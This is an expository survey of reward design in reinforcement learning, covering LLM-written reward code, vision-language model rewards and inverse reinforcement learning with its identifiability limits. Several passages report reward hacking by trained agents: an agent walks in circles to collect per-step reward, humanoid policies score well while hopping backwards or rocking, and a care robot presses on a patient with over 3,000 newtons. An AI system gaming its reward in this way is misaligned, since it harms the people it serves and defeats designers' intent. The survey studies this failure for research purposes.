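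Each side had some advantage in the comparison. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, but Eureka picked its rewards from a large pool based on the same task score that was then used to compare them with the human rewards.

Later methods keep populations of rewards or arrange the candidates in a search tree. Li and colleagues found that these fixed rules leave much of the information from training runs unused. Across seven two-handed tasks, 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt. Their method gives a language-model agent the complete record, and the agent chooses what to read before writing the next batch of rewards. With the same number of training runs, it raised success on ten such tasks by 29.9% over the average of the methods they compared it with.

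But most refinements seem to add little. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compared six published methods with equal training budgets. REvolve was strongest on three of four groups of tasks, and the other methods were hard to tell apart. Of 30 design choices tested one by one, only four clearly helped. Extra rounds also helped less and less, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusts the weights. If so, more rounds are unlikely to fix a reward like GPT-5's for the walker, because the problem there is the sum itself.

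### How much does revision add?

One-shot rewards vary a lot in quality. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested them on small grid puzzles in which an agent has to find keys, open doors or avoid lava. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and had it revise each reward up to three times after short training runs. Average success rates over ten runs were as follows:

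| Puzzle | No added reward | One-shot | Revised | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The 58.3% for DoorKey is an average across rewards that worked almost perfectly and rewards that hardly worked. When the researchers trained agents on five of these rewards with five random starts each, the choice of reward explained an estimated 96% of the variation. On LavaGap, the agent did better with no added reward than with the language model's reward.

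One DoorKey reward gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect this reward and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. Other rewards had errors in how they represented the simulator, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

Some of the gain from revision came from better instructions, because the revision prompts also listed common mistakes. Wang and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which the first attempt got the same list and a full description of the simulator. The models no longer misread the action numbers. With Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, first attempts reached 91% on DoorKey and 84% on KeyCorridor, and revision raised both to 99.9%. With Haiku, revision made KeyCorridor slightly worse. None of the six differences they tested (three models on two puzzles) was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.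 A moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected with only ten runs per case, but revision evidently has less to fix when a strong model gets clear instructions.

### The success measure behind the search

Li and colleagues state the aim of the search as a formula:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R} F(A(R))$$

A fixed learning algorithm trains on a candidate reward $R$ and finds a policy $A(R)$, which a measure $F$ then scores, for instance by its success rate. The language model writes $R$, but someone has to supply $F$. In Eureka's experiments, $F$ came with the benchmark, and for the 20 two-handed tasks it was a test of success or failure. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out this dependence on a ready-made measure.

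So the search already requires much of what a prior reward is meant to supply. It adds a version of the goal that a learner can follow, which is useful when success is easy to test but hard to reach by accident, as with the box on its target. The search doesn't help with the mug, because if $F$ checks only the position of the box, a reward that leads the arm to knock over mugs can score as well as one that doesn't, and the search may return either.

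The measure also has to suit the task. Wang and colleagues' program warned the language model of possible reward hacking whenever an agent earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. Running and hopping tasks have no point at which the agent succeeds, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and sent the warning every round. Haiku then removed parts of the reward that had been helping.

Neither Eureka nor Text2Reward, another method for generating reward code, restricts the language model to potential-based shaping, so a bad reply can change which policy is best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends asking the language model for a number between 0 and 1 for each situation and using it as the potential. Bad numbers can then only slow learning, but someone still has to have written the underlying reward.

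Ma and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ may be missing or may not match what people want. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward. The new runner was a little slower than the one Eureka had produced using $F$, but a large majority of 20 outside viewers preferred it.

A search can also replace $F$ with a second model that watches the agent and judges whether it has completed the task. The Anthropic and Edinburgh researchers built such a method, and it ranked above every published method in their comparison except REvolve. They chose its design using benchmark scores on four tasks, but the ranking held when they excluded those tasks.

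Their results also show that a policy can score well on a benchmark while behaving badly. They trained 67 policies for a simulated humanoid, and nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling. Two of the researchers, the only raters, judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that scored about as well. One hopped while facing backwards, which few people would call a normal walk, and the other rocked in place. The problem therefore lay in the benchmark's reward and not just in habits picked up in training. In a simulated care task, a robot got a good score for scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

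### Rewards from images and video

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can act as the reward function itself. It receives the instruction and a recording of the robot and returns a score. This works on real robots, where no simulator reports the exact position of every object, but it leaves no formula for people to inspect.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 robot recordings. Each model scored progress from 1 (none) to 5 (complete), and its error was the difference between its score and one that people had checked. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained to score progress did best, with an average error of 0.67. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2. GPT-5's average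 error also varied between laboratories, from 0.28 on one laboratory's recordings to 1.37 on another's.

To see what such errors cost, they used different sources of reward to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |
| The researchers' small model | 50% | 80% |
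| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Google built Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for robotics, yet training with it barely improved performance on the first task. All the models named here, apart from the researchers' own, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Some errors are easy to reduce. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model overestimates success when it answers only yes or no. The researchers instead counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which sharply reduced the number of failures it accepted on 40 hand-checked attempts. Reducing this error matters because a learner repeats whatever earns it a reward. Models can also be sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) concerns models that give the same recording contradictory rewards when someone paraphrases the instruction.

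Other errors come from information that video doesn't capture. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human judgements of whether a robot had finished its task matched the benchmark score well for simple arm movements (a correlation of 0.78), but poorly for care tasks (0.36) and humanoids (0.26), where success depends on things like contact force or exact speed. The researchers suspect that a model will struggle with the same tasks people do, and they recommend giving it the relevant measurements along with the video.

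### Does it fail where a person would?

A language model's best guess often goes wrong in the same ways as a person's. GPT-5 found the three quantities that matter for walking but combined them badly. Ma and colleagues suspect that people, too, know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. They base this on the finding that Eureka did better when it started from a human reward than either Eureka or the human reward did alone, even where the human reward was poor. The agent that walked in circles for a reward of 0.02 a step also closely resembles the bicycle that circled its starting point.

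Language models and people also both leave things out of their guesses. In a version of a sweeping task where the robot had only camera images, the reward code could use the positions of the gripper and the goal, and the puck's starting position. GPT-5 gave a weight of 0.9 to the gripper being near the puck's starting position and 0.1 to it being near the goal. In any ordinary layout, the best policy under this reward is to keep the gripper where the puck started. Cao and colleagues' handwritten guess for the same task didn't capture the task much better, since it only penalised the gripper for leaving a corridor around the expected path.

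The consequences are more serious in medicine. In *medR* (2026), a treatment policy trained on GPT-5's reward code for sepsis scored 0.73 for survival but only 0.50 for competence. *medR*, which proposes an alternative method, interprets these scores as a sign that the policy pursues survival through inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment.

A person who knows the simulator well is less likely to misread its action numbers. Language models can also produce rewards that a person probably wouldn't write. On one group of tasks, most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few correlated negatively but worked much better. None of these studies gave people and language models the same task and compared their mistakes one by one, so the evidence that their mistakes are similar comes from separate examples.

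Reward code written by a language model is at least as easy to check as code written by a person. The test that compared a crashed car with a parked one works here too, and it would have shown that the walker can earn half the maximum reward by standing still.

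## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward from behaviour?

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. A driver trades off speed, the distance to the car ahead, the curb, pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a written reward needs an exact weight for each. This difficulty is common, given how many published driving rewards score a crash above staying parked. Yet a competent driver makes these trade-offs on every trip, so a recording of the trip contains information about weights that the driver could not have stated. The main argument for recovered rewards is that people can often demonstrate good behaviour even when they cannot write down a reward for it.

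In classic IRL, the algorithm receives a Markov decision process that is complete except for its reward function, and demonstrations that record the states someone passed through and usually the actions they took. It then has to find a reward function that explains the demonstrations. The main methods differ in what counts as an explanation.

Cao and colleagues note that good demonstrations, recorded as a person steers a robot, are expensive, and that they may not be available at all for complex behaviour.

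### The reward that explains everything

Ng and Russell set a strict standard in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A reward explains a policy only if no other policy earns a higher return under it. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives what this requires. Let $a_1$ be the action the demonstrator takes in state $s$, and let $V(s')$ be the return the demonstrator collects from state $s'$ onwards. For every state $s$ and every other action $a$,

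$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s')$$

In words, the demonstrated action has to lead to states that are, on average, at least as good as those any other action leads to. The reward in $s$ drops out because, in this version, it is the same whatever the demonstrator does next. $V$ is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality, and a standard linear-programming solver can search for rewards that satisfy all of them.

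Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If the reward is 0 everywhere, then $V$ is 0 everywhere and both sides of every inequality are 0, so the zero reward explains any behaviour. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. They pick the reward under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. Doubling every reward would double that margin, so the method also needs a cap on the rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add an optional penalty that favours a reward with few non-zero entries, and describe the original algorithm as an important first step but not very practical.

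Suppose a commuter can take route A or route B to work and always takes A. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the method gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of −1. The gap of 2 comes only from those limits, since a commuter who slightly prefers A and one who detests B would make the same choices. Real demonstrations are nearly always less consistent than this. If the commuter takes B even once, both choices can be optimal only if the two routes have equal rewards.

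### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the right reward and asked only for a policy that does as well as the demonstrator. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted amounts of each feature that it accumulates on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

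The return of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If a learner accumulates the same amount of every feature as the demonstrator, the two have the same return whatever the weights are. A near match gives nearly the same return. For example, if their feature expectations are 0.01 apart and the weight vector has length at most 1, their returns differ by at most 0.01.

The algorithm reaches such a match in rounds:

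1. It starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations.
2. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If this margin is below a chosen tolerance, it stops.
4. Otherwise it trains the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and returns to step 2.

When the procedure stops, no choice of reward weights makes the demonstrator clearly better than every policy in the collection. This includes the true weights, so at least one policy in the collection does almost as well as the demonstrator under the true reward. The designer can look through the policies and choose one, or have an algorithm mix them at random in proportions that make the mixture's features match the demonstrator's.

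To test the method, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled faster than all the others on a highway, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. The features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. In every case the learned policy visibly reproduced the style. The "nasty" driver, who was trying to hit as many cars as possible, was in a collision 11.7% of the time, and the learned policy 13.3%. Here are some of the weights behind two of the policies:

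| Feature | "Nice" style | "Nasty" style |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | −0.077 | 0.234 |
| Off the road, left | −0.044 | −0.110 |
| Left lane | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Middle lane | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| Right lane | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| Off the road, right | −0.004 | −0.006 |

The collision weight has the right sign in both columns, although nobody told the algorithm what either driver wanted. The nasty driver's stated aim did not mention lanes, yet the weights reward the middle and right lanes. Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights. They also had no true reward to score the results against, and picked each policy by inspection after 30 rounds.

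A second experiment compared the method with copying the demonstrator's actions. The grid had 16,384 cells divided into 64 regions, only a few of which carried any reward. The algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations. A learner that repeated the demonstrator's action in cells the demonstrator had visited, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. Estimating 64 weights, one for each region, is much easier than estimating the right action in every cell.

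The method also tolerates features that miss a small part of the true reward. If some weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward in every state, the loss grows only in proportion to the largest gap. For someone who wants a prior reward, the main limitation is that the guarantee covers the policies and not the weights, which serve only to find the next policy in each round.

### Putting probabilities on rewards

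Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the demand for optimal behaviour with a model in which the demonstrator is merely more likely to choose better actions. In its simplest form,

$$P(a \mid s, r) \propto e^{Q^*(s,a)}$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and then following the best policy under reward $r$. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior over rewards, and the answer is a distribution over rewards.

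Two hypotheses about the commuter, that route A is better by 1 and that route B is better by 1, each have a prior probability of 0.5. The commuter takes A with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 0.73, under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. The commuter takes A on four days out of five. The first hypothesis gives this record a probability of 0.077 and the second gives it 0.0038, so the posterior probability that A is better is about 95%. The one trip by route B lowers this probability a little but doesn't rule out the first hypothesis.

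The zero reward also loses its advantage. It implies that the commuter chooses by coin toss every morning, so the same record has a probability of 0.031, less than half its probability under the first hypothesis.

Real problems have infinitely many candidate rewards, so the algorithm samples from the posterior by moving from one candidate to another in small random steps. This is slow because it has to solve a planning problem to get $Q^*$ for each new candidate. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reverses the calculation by sampling Q-values and computing the reward that would produce them, which takes one step of arithmetic per state and action. The paper reports that this method handles larger problems than the earlier sampler and works in continuous spaces.

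A designer who needs a single prior reward still has to reduce the distribution to one function, for example by taking its average.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found problems with both preceding methods. Feature matching offers no principle for choosing among the many policies that can have the same feature expectations. The Bayesian model gives one answer, but it distorts the probabilities of whole routes because it scores each action separately.

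They illustrate this with three equally good routes from one place to another. Routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch and then fork, while route 3 is separate from the start. At the first junction, the Bayesian model gives each of the two actions a probability of 50%. Routes 1 and 2 divide the 50% for the shared stretch equally, so they get 25% each. Now suppose that drivers take each route a third of the time. Two thirds of them then choose the shared stretch, and the model can account for this only if routes 1 and 2 are better than route 3 by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, even though the drivers have no preference.

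Ziebart and colleagues instead assign probabilities to whole paths. Of all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average features, they choose the one with maximum entropy, which means the one that adds no preferences beyond those the features require. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has a simple form. If $f_\zeta$ lists the features added up along path $\zeta$, and $\theta$ is the vector of reward weights, then

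$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

$Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, so each of the three routes now has a probability of one third. A path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

The best weights are those that give the demonstrations the highest probability. To find them, the algorithm starts from any weights and repeatedly adjusts them along the gradient of the average log-likelihood $L$:

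$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the demonstrator's average feature count, and the sum is the average that the current weights predict. Each feature's weight goes up when the demonstrator's average is higher than the predicted one and down when it is lower. The adjustments stop when the two averages agree, so the method matches feature counts, as Abbeel and Ng's does. When each action has only one possible outcome, $L$ has no local maxima below the global maximum where the search could get stuck.

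Consider a commuter who takes route A on 80% of days and route B on 20%. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The model predicts route A with probability $e^\Delta/(e^\Delta + 1)$, and the gradient with respect to $\Delta$ is 0.8 minus this prediction:

| $\Delta$ | Predicted share of A | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.08 |

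The search ends where $e^\Delta = 0.8/0.2 = 4$, so the recovered difference is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Unlike the gap of 2 in Ng and Russell's method, this number comes from the data. If the commuter took A every day, the gradient would never reach 0 and $\Delta$ would grow forever, unless a penalty on large weights stopped it.

The size of $\Delta$ also depends on how consistent the demonstrator is. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a version with a rationality parameter $k$ that multiplies the returns in the exponent. With $k = 2$, the commuter responds twice as strongly to any difference between the routes. The condition becomes $e^{2\Delta} = 4$, and the same 80% gives a $\Delta$ of 0.69. The behaviour determines only the product $k\Delta$, so the designer has to assume a value for $k$, which can be wrong.

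### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 taxi drivers whose cars recorded their positions for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles. Twenty-two features described a route by its turns and its miles on each kind of road. The network had over 300,000 road segments, and the number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so they can't all be listed. The algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways onward from each segment. These sums give the probability of each turn. It then works forwards from the start to calculate the expected number of times the driver uses each segment, which is all the gradient requires. To save time, the researchers limited the comparison to reasonably good routes.

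They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points:

| Method | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Largest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| One action at a time | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The "largest margin" method builds on Ng and Russell's idea. Maximum entropy improves on the fastest route by 6.4 percentage points of shared distance. The largest-margin method improves on it by less than half as much, while scoring one action at a time comes within about one point of maximum entropy. The differences from maximum entropy are statistically significant. The test measures how well the reward predicts routes on familiar roads, which is easier to check than whether the reward is correct.

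The weights are informative in their own right because the researchers could convert them into seconds of driving time. For example, the drivers behaved as if each additional road segment added 1.4 seconds to the trip. This penalty, which a taxi driver would probably not have thought to write down, discourages routes made up of many short streets.

The simple formula is only approximate when actions have uncertain outcomes. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, gives a probability for each action, as the Bayesian model does. But it values a state by all the good options from there, whereas the Bayesian model counts only the best one. With $k = 1$, the fork into routes 1 and 2 is therefore worth $\ln 2$ more than a single route, so the shared stretch gets two thirds of the probability and each of the three routes again gets one third. Most later work with neural networks builds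 on this version.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The taxi method needs a complete map and a list of features. For a robot with many joints, the designer usually has neither the transition probabilities nor good features. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which needs only demonstrations and a simulator or robot to practise on. A neural network represents the reward, and a policy trained alongside it produces behaviour to compare with the demonstrations.

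A second component, the discriminator, estimates whether a given step came from the demonstrator or from the learning policy. Its formula is

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $f$ is a function that the algorithm learns and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes action $a$. Suppose this probability is 0.2 and $e^f$ is 0.6. Then $D$ is 0.75, so the discriminator puts the chance that the step came from the demonstrator at 75%.

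The training loop is as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator to tell these steps from the demonstrated ones.
3. Give each of the policy's steps the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$.
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and start again.

In the example, the reward in step 3 is $\ln 3$, or 1.10, so the policy will take this action more often. If $e^f$ were 0.1, the reward would be −0.69 and the policy would take it less often. The expression simplifies to $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, the learned reward plus a bonus for actions the policy rarely takes. Fu and colleagues show that, when the policy keeps up with the changing reward, the discriminator's training follows the same kind of gradient as maximum entropy IRL, with the policy's own runs replacing the sum over all paths.

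If training succeeds, the policy behaves like the demonstrator and the discriminator cannot distinguish the two, so $D$ is 0.5 everywhere. Then $e^f$ equals the demonstrator's probability of each action, which makes $f$ the *advantage*, the return from taking an action minus the return normally available from that state. An advantage reproduces the demonstrated behaviour well, but it depends on the environment the demonstrator acted in. If the way to a goal leads left around a wall, going left has a high advantage, and $f$ still favours going left after someone moves the wall.

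AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, with $h$ as the potential. When each action has only one possible outcome and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage is $r^*(s) + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, where $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from $s$. The two expressions have the same form, so $g$ can represent the reward and $h$ the value of each state. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ then equals the true reward plus a constant, if the environment's states are linked closely enough. If $g$ may also depend on the action, it can include the shaping terms, and the proof no longer applies.

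They tested the split by changing the environment after recovering the reward. In a small maze, the demonstrations went around a wall on the left, but in the test the only way around was on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. They also recovered a reward from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl on the other two legs. It scored 130 on average, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy that another method had copied from the intact robot.

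When the environment stayed the same, restricting the reward to depend only on the state sometimes lowered performance. On a running task with a simulated half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only one, probably because the benchmark's reward includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action. In all these experiments, the demonstrator was a policy that the researchers had trained on the true reward, so it fitted the method's assumptions better than a person would.

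### What to keep after training

To use the result as a prior reward, a designer freezes the reward network and discards the discriminator and the policy. In the state-only version, the designer keeps $g$ and drops $h$, which contains information about the training environment. In the residual experiments, Cao and colleagues trained AIRL on 50 demonstrations per task, or 100 when the robot had only camera images, then rescaled the recovered reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and used it as the fixed prior reward. For the camera tasks, they also reused the image-processing part of the network in the new policy.

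Some methods that train a discriminator on demonstrations don't produce a reusable reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, uses almost the same loop with an ordinary discriminator. During training, the discriminator's output guides the policy towards the demonstrator's behaviour. Once the policy matches that behaviour, the ideal discriminator returns 0.5 for every state and action, so a new learner given this output as its reward would receive the same reward whatever it did.

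AIRL's discriminator also ends up at 0.5, but its formula explicitly contains the policy's action probabilities. $f$ has to match them for the output to be 0.5, so the information about the demonstrator remains in $f$. This makes little difference when the goal is to copy a behaviour in an unchanged environment. Fu and colleagues gave AIRL and GAIL 50 demonstrations on four standard tasks, and the two methods' scores were close. GAIL is a reasonable choice for a designer who wants only the policy.

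### Demonstrations made of text

The same mathematics applies to a language model. The state is the prompt and the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a demonstration is an answer that a person wrote. Maximum entropy IRL raises the reward of the person's answers and lowers the reward of the model's answers until the two match on the features the reward uses. This resembles learning from preference labels in which the person's answer is always labelled as preferred, except that nobody has compared the two answers, and the model's may be better.

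Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers trains the model to copy the demonstrator's wording directly. A recovered reward can also score answers that no person wrote, so the model can be trained further by trial and error.

AIRL's state-only restriction has little effect for language models, because the text after each token already includes that token. The restriction is meant to keep a reward valid when the environment's dynamics change, which matters less here because adding a token to a text always has the same result. But the prompts do change. A reward fitted to answers about cooking may score answers about medicine inaccurately, and AIRL's proof doesn't rule this out.

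## How much of the true reward do demonstrations determine?

Even with the right model of the demonstrator and unlimited demonstrations, which reveal the exact probability of every action in every state, an algorithm can't work out the true reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much is missing with a count. In a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward for each action in each state consists of 40 numbers. The demonstrations supply only three independent numbers per state, because the four probabilities must add up to 1. That gives 30 numbers in total, which leaves ten free, one for each state.

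These free numbers are the values of the states. For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, one can pick any value $v(s)$ for every state, and exactly one reward then produces both those values and the observed behaviour $\pi$:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

A demonstrator may favour an action because it gives a high immediate reward or because it leads to a good state. Behaviour in a single environment shows only the combined effect of these two reasons.

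### Changes that leave the behaviour the same

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward can't be detected from demonstrations. For the Bayesian and maximum causal entropy models of a noisy demonstrator, these changes are potential-based shaping and redistribution over next states. As an example of redistribution, suppose an action leads to a dry road half the time and an icy one otherwise. A reward of 2 in both cases has the same average as 12 for dry and −8 for icy, so both versions lead to the same choices. Redistribution also allows any reward for a transition that never happens.

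A demonstrator who always acts optimally reveals less. The reward may then change in any way that keeps the best actions best. Formally, a new reward $r'$ is allowed if there are numbers $\Psi(s)$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every action, with equality for exactly those actions that were best before. $\Psi(s)$ is the best return from $s$ under the new reward, and the other actions may fall short of it by any amount.

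Suppose a commuter has three routes, worth 1, 0.9 and −10, and always takes the first. Rewards of 1, −10 and 0.9 would explain that choice equally well. If the commuter chose noisily, they would take the second route nearly as often as the first and almost never take the third, which would distinguish the two sets of rewards.

As long as the environment stays the same, these ambiguities don't harm a learner that finds the best policy. Shaping and redistribution also preserve the ranking of all other policies, so even a mediocre learner can compare policies correctly. The extra changes allowed by assuming an optimal demonstrator don't preserve that ranking. For example, a learner that never discovers the first route would prefer the third route to the second under the second set of rewards, and would lose 10.9 by taking it.

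### The jammed door

After a change in the environment, the same ambiguities can be disastrous. Consider an agent at a starting point S with two actions. "Short" leads straight to the goal G. "Long" leads through a door to L, from which one more step leads to G. The true reward is 1 on reaching G, and the discount factor is 0.9. Now shape this reward with a potential of 5 at L and 0 elsewhere:

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
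|---|---|---|
| "Short", from S to G | 1 | 1 |
| "Long", from S to L | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| From L to G | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |

"Short" returns 1 under both rewards. "Long" returns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the true reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under the shaped one. A noisy demonstrator would take "short" 52.5% of the time under either reward, so an IRL algorithm could infer either one, however much data it had.

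Suppose it returns the shaped one, and the designer stores it as a reward for each action in each state. If the door then jams, "long" leaves the agent at S, but the agent still collects 4.5 each time it tries the door. Trying at every step forever is worth 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45, compared with 1 for going to the goal, so the agent stays at the door and never reaches G.

The guarantee that potential-based shaping is safe in every environment holds only when the designer computes the shaping from the state the agent actually reaches. After the jam, this would give "long" a reward of 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The guarantee doesn't cover the stored 4.5, which was computed on the assumption that the action leads to L.

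Storing a reward for each combination of state, action and next state doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the demonstrations, "long" never led from S back to S, so they don't limit the reward for that transition. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action has different consequences in the new environment, its average reward there can be any number while the reward function still fits the demonstrations perfectly.

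Changing the discount factor can lead the agent to choose wrongly even if every door works. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that rewards which explain the same behaviour under one discount factor can have different best policies under another. In the door example, lowering the discount factor to 0.8 makes "long" worth 4.5 + 0.8 × (−4) = 1.3 under the shaped reward. The agent now prefers "long" to "short," although the true return of "long" has dropped to 0.8. Designers often adjust the discount factor to make training work, and they can't tell from a recovered reward that this is unsafe.

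### Rewards that depend only on the state

The state-only version of AIRL stores no reward for "long". Fu and colleagues also prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, any recovered reward that gives the best policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

Their guarantee requires chains of links to connect all the states, where two states are linked if the agent could reach either in one step from the same state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found this condition imprecise about actions and, on some readings, too weak. With only one action available, for example, all the states might be linked, but watching the agent would reveal nothing about its reward. Their corrected version also requires that every action has only one possible outcome, or that each state offers at least as many independent actions as there are possible next states. Actions are independent if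 none of them just mixes the effects of the others.

In the door example, S isn't linked to the other states because no move leads there. Every run passes through S once, so its reward adds the same amount to both routes, and the demonstrations don't determine it. A state-only reward could therefore still be positive at S, and the agent would stay there once the door jammed. If the demonstrator could also have waited at S, then S, L and G would be linked, and how often the demonstrator waited would show the reward at S.

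Under these conditions, the recovered reward equals the true one plus a constant. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows that two state rewards lead to the same best policies in every possible task only if they differ by a constant, so the recovered reward contains everything needed to choose a policy. An unknown scale is also harmless when the agent has no other source of reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares it to counting money in dollars or cents.

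If reaching the goal ends the run, adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is best. For example, adding 0.2 to every step makes waiting at S forever worth 2, while going straight to G is worth 1.2. This problem doesn't arise in the proofs because rewards there still count after the agent reaches the goal. A designer who ends runs at the goal has to count those later rewards too, or choose the constant so that the reward for each step after arrival is zero.

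The larger drawback is that the true reward may depend on the action, as it does when effort matters. In that case, there may be no state-only reward that explains the behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch suggest looking for the values that bring the reward as close to state-only as possible, which keeps the dependence on actions small but gives up the guarantee.

### Watching in more than one environment

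Another remedy allows the reward to depend on actions but needs more varied demonstrations. Call the unknown rewards in the door example $a$ for "short," $b$ for "long" and $c$ for the step from L to G. With a discount factor of 0.9, the demonstrator takes "short" 52.5% of the time, which shows that it is better by 0.1. A second demonstrator with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 takes it 62.2% of the time, which shows a difference of 0.5:

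$$a - b - 0.9c = 0.1 \qquad\qquad a - b - 0.5c = 0.5$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $0.4c = 0.4$, so $c = 1$. This rules out the shaped reward, under which $c$ was −4. It also shows that $a - b = 1$, but the actual values of the two rewards at S remain unknown unless the demonstrators could also have waited there.

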